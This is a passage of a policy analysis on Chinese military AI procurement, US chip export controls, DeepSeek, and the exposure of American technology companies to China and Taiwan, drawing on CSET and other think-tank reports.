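Probasco and colleagues think decision support matters especially to the PLA because its leaders doubt their own officers' judgment. Software that recommends a course of action could make up for a commander's inexperience, or let his superiors worry less about what he will do. The requests do not establish this motive, since an army with excellent officers might order the same software, and Probasco and colleagues rely on other research for the claim about distrust. The War on the Rocks analysis of the PLA's newspaper also supports their view, linking Xi's purges to the military's enthusiasm for AI.

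If the theory is right, the officers who most need the software are also the least able to notice its mistakes. Probasco and colleagues fear that relying too much on the software could lead to miscalculation and escalation.

Probasco and colleagues are particularly worried that Chinese decision-support software could misinterpret American signals. If the United States sent an aircraft carrier toward Taiwan to discourage an attack, American officials would expect Chinese officials to see it as a warning. But a program trained on news reports and past ship movements might classify it as preparation for a strike, and its users might not be able to find out why. Probasco and colleagues argue that Washington may have to rethink how it sends such messages if the PLA comes to rely on software to interpret them. They also renew Bresnick's call for talks, this time on the responsible use of decision-support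 software.

### The argument of *China's AI Arsenal*

In March 2026 the three CSET researchers presented their findings in *Foreign Affairs*. They argue that China is experimenting with the AI it already has rather than waiting for a breakthrough, in the belief that small improvements will add up. The United States still leads in computing power, technical talent and operational experience. But the two militaries are working on many of the same things, such as cheap drones and networks that connect all their forces, and any technical lead may be short-lived. The winner will be the side that is faster at putting useful systems into service on a large scale.

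The authors therefore want the Pentagon to buy and test new technology faster, train its people to use AI, and work more closely with the leading AI companies. They criticize the US government's public dispute with Anthropic, which it had declared a supply chain risk.

They also describe a danger in the PLA's interest in public data. If its software analyzes social media and commercial satellite images, an enemy has a reason to flood social media with false signals or disrupt the satellite companies. Such an attack might be meant only to confuse the software, but could cause an escalation neither side wanted.

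The *Foreign Affairs* essay makes a bolder claim than the report behind it. The essay says its analysis shows "the PLA is delivering", and gives the development of drone swarms as an example, but the report says it could not determine how far the PLA was succeeding in adopting these technologies. The report is the better guide here, since a request for a drone swarm shows only that someone wants one. The essay does acknowledge the PLA's shortage of data, and adds that the war in Ukraine has shown how hard it is to use autonomous drones well even once they are built.

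### American chips and DeepSeek

Probasco and colleagues also found requests for advanced chips from the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and for language models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained its models on American hardware. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick followed up with newer documents in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They still found many of these, despite China's February 2025 rules against publishing military secrets online.

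In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek's models and carry out "intelligent attack". In August another unit asked for a DeepSeek model to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. There were also requests to use DeepSeek for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and for propaganda.

Some units want the chips themselves. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100s, which the United States does not allow China to buy, for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling with DeepSeek and Alibaba models. In July 2024 a unit tried to rent time on a supercomputer and required the supplier to offer Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

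Other researchers have found the same demand. Costello (2026) examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for the data company WireScreen and found that US export controls had caused shortages and friction but had not stopped the PLA from getting Nvidia chips. According to The Wire China, PLA units and academies asked for specific models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for the A100 or A800.

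Nvidia argues that the quantities are trivial. A spokesman said that advanced AI systems usually need at least a hundred thousand chips, Tom's Hardware reported. Sixteen H100s are indeed too few to train a leading model, but they are enough to run a model that DeepSeek has already trained, which is how the PLA laboratory planned to use them. McFaul and Bresnick say they can't tell how many American chips the PLA has, and note that many requests require Chinese technology. They have promised fuller papers on the PLA's demand for language models and computing power.

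### Whom to restrict

Most of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in the 2025 report are not under US sanctions. McFaul and colleagues nevertheless oppose blanket restrictions on American researchers who work with Chinese universities, which they say could end useful partnerships and damage American science. They add that unilateral US restrictions could hurt American companies. They would rather have officials, companies and universities use detailed evidence to judge the risk of each Chinese partner.

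Their data shows how hard that would be. They compared the 51 universities that had won at least two contracts with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's list, which rates Chinese universities by their closeness to the military. The institute rated 29 of them as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and did not list the other eight. An American university that checked only the list would have missed that East China Normal University, rated low risk, had won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles understand their surroundings.

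Bresnick wants tighter limits on the flow of chips into China, and told The Wire China that "there's more we can do." He and McFaul argue that China's best models come from its commercial laboratories and that the PLA uses them, so slowing those laboratories would also slow the PLA. But the same reasoning would justify keeping chips from any leading Chinese AI company, even one that has never sold anything to the military. That is much less targeted than the approach he and his co-authors recommend for universities.

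## American technology companies, Taiwan and the sale of AI chips

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American technology companies helped the Ukrainians hold out. SpaceX's Starlink satellites kept Ukrainian troops connected despite damage to cell towers, Microsoft and Cisco defended Ukrainian networks, and Amazon helped the government move more than 10 million gigabytes of data out of the country. This cost the companies little, because they did hardly any business in Russia. Some of them would have far more to lose if they helped Taiwan against China.

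In *Which Ties Will Bind?*, Bresnick, Luong and Curlee (2024) compared the ties to Russia and China of 18 American companies that had given Ukraine military or technical help. They looked for each company's revenue, suppliers, employees, research centres and data centres in both countries, as well as its venture capital, private equity and greenfield investments there. Greenfield investment means building or expanding facilities rather than buying existing companies. They counted Hong Kong and Macau as part of China.

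Seven of the 18 companies did business in Russia before the invasion, and none depended on the Russian market. Apple, Google and Microsoft each earned less than 1% of their revenue there. Russia seized Google's main bank account in the country and later fined the company $370 million, but Google could bear losses on this scale. All of the seven except Cloudflare, an internet security company, scaled back or pulled out.

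### What the companies have in China

Ten of the 18 companies, including Palantir, SpaceX and three satellite imaging firms, have little or no business in China. Tesla, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft have extensive ties there, while Cloudflare, Google, Oracle and Cisco have weaker ones.

The four most exposed companies depend on China for different things. Apple and Tesla have customers and production there. Amazon mainly relies on China for manufacturing, with 719 of the 2,226 sites that make its branded products located there. Microsoft earned only 1.8% of its 2019 revenue in China, but researchers at its laboratory there, Microsoft Research Asia, wrote or co-wrote over 9% of the company's AI conference papers.

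Tesla spent about $6.8 billion on 18 projects in China between 2003 and mid-2023, 32% of its greenfield investment worldwide. Most of the money went into manufacturing, mainly a $5 billion factory in Shanghai. In 2022 that factory built 711,000 cars, 52% of Tesla's total. Chinese sales brought in $18.2 billion that year, more than 22% of the company's revenue. Tesla ships about half of its Chinese-made cars to Europe.

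Suppose Beijing blockaded Taiwan and wanted Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, to withhold Starlink service from the island. Officials could find a reason to close Tesla's Shanghai factory. At 2022 rates, a three-month closure would reduce Tesla's production by about 178,000 cars, or 13% of a year's output. Officials could also stop exports, which would hurt Tesla's sales in Europe, or pressure the Chinese companies that make up 40% of its battery suppliers. Bresnick and colleagues also mention fines, boycotts, pressure on local employees and seizure of assets, but they do not predict what Beijing would do.

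China has used such methods before. In 2010 it stopped rare earth exports to Japan during a maritime dispute. In 2016 it restricted the Chinese business of Lotte, a South Korean conglomerate, in a dispute over an American missile defence system in South Korea.

Taiwan's government reportedly avoids Starlink because of Musk's interests in China, although SpaceX itself has no visible business there. The government signed a contract with Eutelsat, a European satellite company, and was reportedly talking to Amazon about satellite internet, according to *Big Tech in Taiwan* (Bresnick 2025). Yet Amazon is one of the four companies with the most extensive ties to China. Taiwanese officials may trust Amazon's managers more than Musk, a difference that counting factories would not reveal.

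Bresnick and his co-authors found that about 80% of Apple's suppliers operate in China. At a Senate hearing in November 2024, Senator Josh Hawley took this to mean that the suppliers were based there, and Bresnick explained that 80% have at least one facility in the country, according to Rev's transcript, *Senate Hearing on Cybersecurity Threats*. He added that the share of Apple's main products assembled in China, which their report put at 95%, was falling. The 19% of Apple's revenue attributed to "China" also includes Taiwan, because Apple reports the two together.

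### What they have in Taiwan

A company might also have property and staff to protect in Taiwan. In July 2025 Bresnick published a study of the same companies' ties to the island, leaving out their well-known dependence on its advanced semiconductors. The number of companies had fallen to 17 because Google had bought one of them, the cybersecurity company Mandiant.

Most of the companies active in both places have closer ties to China. The two reports' estimates of greenfield investment show how large the difference can be:

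| | China, 2003 to mid-2023 | Taiwan, 2003 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | $6.8 billion | none |
| Microsoft | $2.1 billion | $281 million |
| Amazon | $1.4 billion | $261 million |
| Apple | $1.17 billion | $394 million |
| Oracle | $472 million | none |
| Cisco | $439 million | $118 million |
| Google | $137 million | $1.39 billion |

These figures come from a database of announced projects. Many of the values are estimates, and the database omits some of the newest sites and does not subtract what companies later sell or close. Amazon promised in 2024 to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing in Taiwan and opened a data centre there in June 2025, so its investment on the island may soon exceed its recorded investment in China. But it lists only 41 suppliers in Taiwan and would still depend far more on Chinese factories.

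Google is the only large company with a bigger presence in Taiwan than in China. It has run a data centre on the island since 2013, and a Google vice president has called Taiwan the company's largest centre for hardware research outside the United States. In June 2025 it was advertising 195 jobs there, compared with 68 at Amazon and 29 at Apple. About $380 million of its investment in Taiwan was for two data centres that do not seem to be operating, but even without them Google has spent more than seven times as much in Taiwan as in China.

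Google's charitable arm helps to fund CSET, so a similar result from someone with no part in the study is useful. Stone Fish, who heads the business intelligence firm Strategy Risks and testified at the same hearing as Bresnick, ranked 250 large American companies by their exposure to China in 2023. Apple came third, Tesla fourth, Microsoft 20th, Amazon 31st and Google 145th. His index also covers political partnerships and human rights, and he acknowledges that it involves subjective judgements. Facebook's owner, Meta, ranked 18th but is missing from Bresnick's reports because he studied only companies that he and his co-authors had identified as helping Ukraine.

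### Why exposure does not predict conduct

All 18 companies helped Ukraine and had little to lose in Russia, so the Ukrainian case can't establish that a company with a lot to lose in China would abandon Taiwan. Bresnick does not claim that it would. To learn whether business ties hold companies back, he would have needed to compare the 18 with companies that had large Russian operations, and with others that had little in Russia but did nothing.

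Companies also respond to public opinion, their own values and their home government. Bresnick and colleagues point out that these companies rely more on the American market than on China's, and that Washington would probably impose sanctions in a Taiwan crisis. Beijing also has reasons for restraint, since Apple's suppliers alone reportedly employ three million people in China.

The effect of Chinese pressure would probably depend heavily on the kind of crisis. A threat to close a factory works only while the owner has some hope of keeping it. In a full-scale war, sanctions and broken supply lines might shut Tesla's Shanghai plant whatever Musk did about Starlink, so he would have less to gain by pleasing Beijing. Pressure might work better in a blockade or a long period of threats, when business continues and executives can believe that the crisis will pass.

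Assets in Taiwan, too, could give a company a reason to help defend the island or a reason to leave. Tesla has reportedly told its Taiwanese suppliers to move production elsewhere. Many companies also have ties to both Taiwan and China through the same partners. Foxconn, Pegatron and Wistron, for example, are Taiwanese but make Apple products in China, where Beijing could put pressure on them.

The companies' largest stake in Taiwan may be their dependence on its most advanced chips, which Bresnick left out of the table. Apple could replace an office in Taipei much more easily than it could replace those chips. Bresnick acknowledges that losing them would be a serious strategic problem for these companies, and that risk might matter more to their decisions than everything in the table.

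### How far to cut the ties

In his Senate testimony, Bresnick (2024) recommended that Congress help companies move some production out of China, with incentives and with partnerships between American companies and suppliers in other countries. He also wanted the government to require companies to disclose their foreign revenue, suppliers and research, particularly in risky countries. These disclosures would fill some of the largest gaps in his data, since Google, Amazon and Oracle do not publish their revenue from China. He also recommended that companies that depend heavily on China plan for a Taiwan crisis and tell the government about the plans and their difficulties.

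Bresnick and Probasco argued in *In a Taiwan conflict, tough choices could come for Big Tech*, an April 2024 opinion piece for the website Breaking Defense, that the Pentagon should be able to sign contracts quickly in a crisis rather than rely on companies' charity. SpaceX and others had at first helped Ukraine for free. The two researchers also wanted the Pentagon to invest in alternatives to Musk's rockets and satellites, and executives to decide in advance whether they would work with the American or Taiwanese military, and on what conditions.

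Bresnick does not want American companies to leave China altogether. He told the Senate that mutual dependence can steady relations and "act as a brake on conflict". He and Probasco argued that cutting all the ties before a war would leave less to lose by starting it.

The same business ties restrain both China and the United States. Beijing could threaten Tesla's factory, but closing it would also put Chinese workers out of a job. Bresnick asks Congress to find the best balance but does not say how much dependence would be too much. Trade also does not reliably prevent war, since Russia invaded Ukraine while selling gas to Europe.

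*US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China*, a 2026 report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes a fuller argument for staying. In 2023, American companies sold about 70% of what they produced in China, worth $441 billion, to customers inside the country. ITIF argues that if they left, Chinese rivals would take those sales and grow stronger. By staying, American companies earn money for research, recruit Chinese engineers, learn about the market and make Chinese users dependent on American technology.

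ITIF and Bresnick both oppose forcing companies out of China, and both want more transparency. ITIF also favours moving production that does not serve Chinese customers, but it thinks producing in China for the Chinese market should not be controversial. However, those sales would also be a weakness in a Taiwan crisis. Even if Tesla moved its export production to another country, Beijing could threaten its billions of dollars in Chinese sales.

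They also disagree about how much China would suffer if the companies left. Bresnick expects that China could lose millions of jobs in the short term, while ITIF expects no net change, because Chinese companies would replace the American ones. ITIF's view is more plausible for products sold inside China than for iPhones that Chinese workers assemble for the rest of the world, since Apple could eventually have those made elsewhere. If ITIF is right, Beijing has less reason to treat American companies leniently, and their presence in China does less to restrain conflict than Bresnick hopes.

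### Selling chips to China

Bresnick takes a harder line on AI chips than on factories and phones. The United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China since 2022. In an opinion piece for The Hill on 3 December 2025, he and McFaul warned that relaxing the controls would create serious security risks. They cited new evidence that the Chinese military was acquiring and using American chips, according to CSET's *China wants an AI-powered military built with Nvidia chips* (2025).

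President Trump relaxed the controls anyway. On 8 December he announced that American companies could sell high-end chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, called the decision a "pay-to-play scheme".

As of July 2026, Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to licensed Chinese customers, but not its more advanced Blackwell chips, The Wire China reported. Beijing was blocking H200 imports, although Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that a small number of sales had gone through. Many members of Congress want tighter rules. By April they had proposed dozens of bills to restrict China's access to chips and related technology, but Congress had passed none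 of them.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants developers everywhere, including in China, to build on American technology. Tom's Hardware reported that he told an interviewer the Chinese military would avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. But Chinese companies face the same risk, and if it is enough to deter the military, it should also discourage companies from becoming dependent on Nvidia.

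Another argument for looser controls, from an analysis by the think tank Brookings, is that strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to increasingly capable Chinese chips. This argument depends on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, not being close. If it is close, even a short American lead could matter enormously.

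In his June 2026 essay for Perry World House, Bresnick replies that Beijing wants to use American chips now while building an industry that can replace them. The government has told data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers and chip factories to get half of their tools domestically. It has been spending heavily on semiconductors for over a decade and expects Washington to restrict supplies again. Bresnick therefore thinks that strict controls would add little to China's drive for self-sufficiency but would slow its work on AI.

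Bresnick has strong evidence that China still needs foreign chips. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will reportedly make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which together will have less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that China has "millions of domestic chips, more than enough for every military use". China could have enough chips for its military and still need foreign ones, because running software for a military takes far less computing power than training the best models for a whole country.

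Bresnick is less convincing on self-sufficiency. Beijing may keep subsidizing chipmakers whatever Washington does, but Huawei also needs customers. Chinese companies that can buy H200s may buy fewer Huawei chips, leaving Huawei with less money and experience. Beijing's decision to block H200 imports suggests that it sees this danger. That decision supports the claim that American sales could hold back Chinese chipmakers, but it also shows that they can do so only if Beijing allows the imports.

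### DeepSeek and the spread of Chinese models

American chips can also help the PLA indirectly, through the DeepSeek models that its units have requested. In January 2026 the House Select Committee on China alleged that Nvidia's support for DeepSeek had ended up helping a model used by the Chinese military, as AFP's *US lawmakers say Nvidia AI tech 'powering China's military'* (2026) reports. Bresnick sees this route as another reason for tight controls.

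Brookings draws almost the opposite lesson from DeepSeek. DeepSeek and Alibaba built highly capable open-source models, which anyone can download, and won users around the world in 2025 despite the controls. Zhipu, another Chinese company, built its latest model with Huawei chips, and the model costs much less than comparable American ones. This shows that the controls have not kept Chinese companies from competing abroad, though they may still have held them back. With more chips, the same companies might have built better models or served more foreign customers.

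Chinese laboratories and the PLA have other ways around chip controls. McFaul and Bresnick note that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories reportedly trained models on the answers of a stronger American model, a technique called distillation. A laboratory can do this without buying the chips used to train the original. ByteDance and Alibaba train models on advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Once a company has released an open model, the PLA can keep using it even if Washington later cuts off the company's chip supply.

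Bresnick accepts that smugglers evade export controls by using shell companies and sending goods through third countries, and he wants much stronger enforcement. Ordinary resellers are also hard to police. The Wire China found that at least 23 of the more than 120 Chinese companies on Nvidia's partner list had won bids since 2022 to supply organizations that the United States has blacklisted for their military ties. The records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products, and Nvidia replied that joining its partner network does not mean a company receives any.

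Even strictly enforced export controls would not stop much of the PLA's AI work, since software that recognizes objects in images often runs on ordinary chips. In his Perry World House essay, Bresnick calls the controls a "delaying tactic" that gives the Pentagon time. He wants it to use that time to protect American forces from AI-enabled surveillance and prepare for large amounts of false information.
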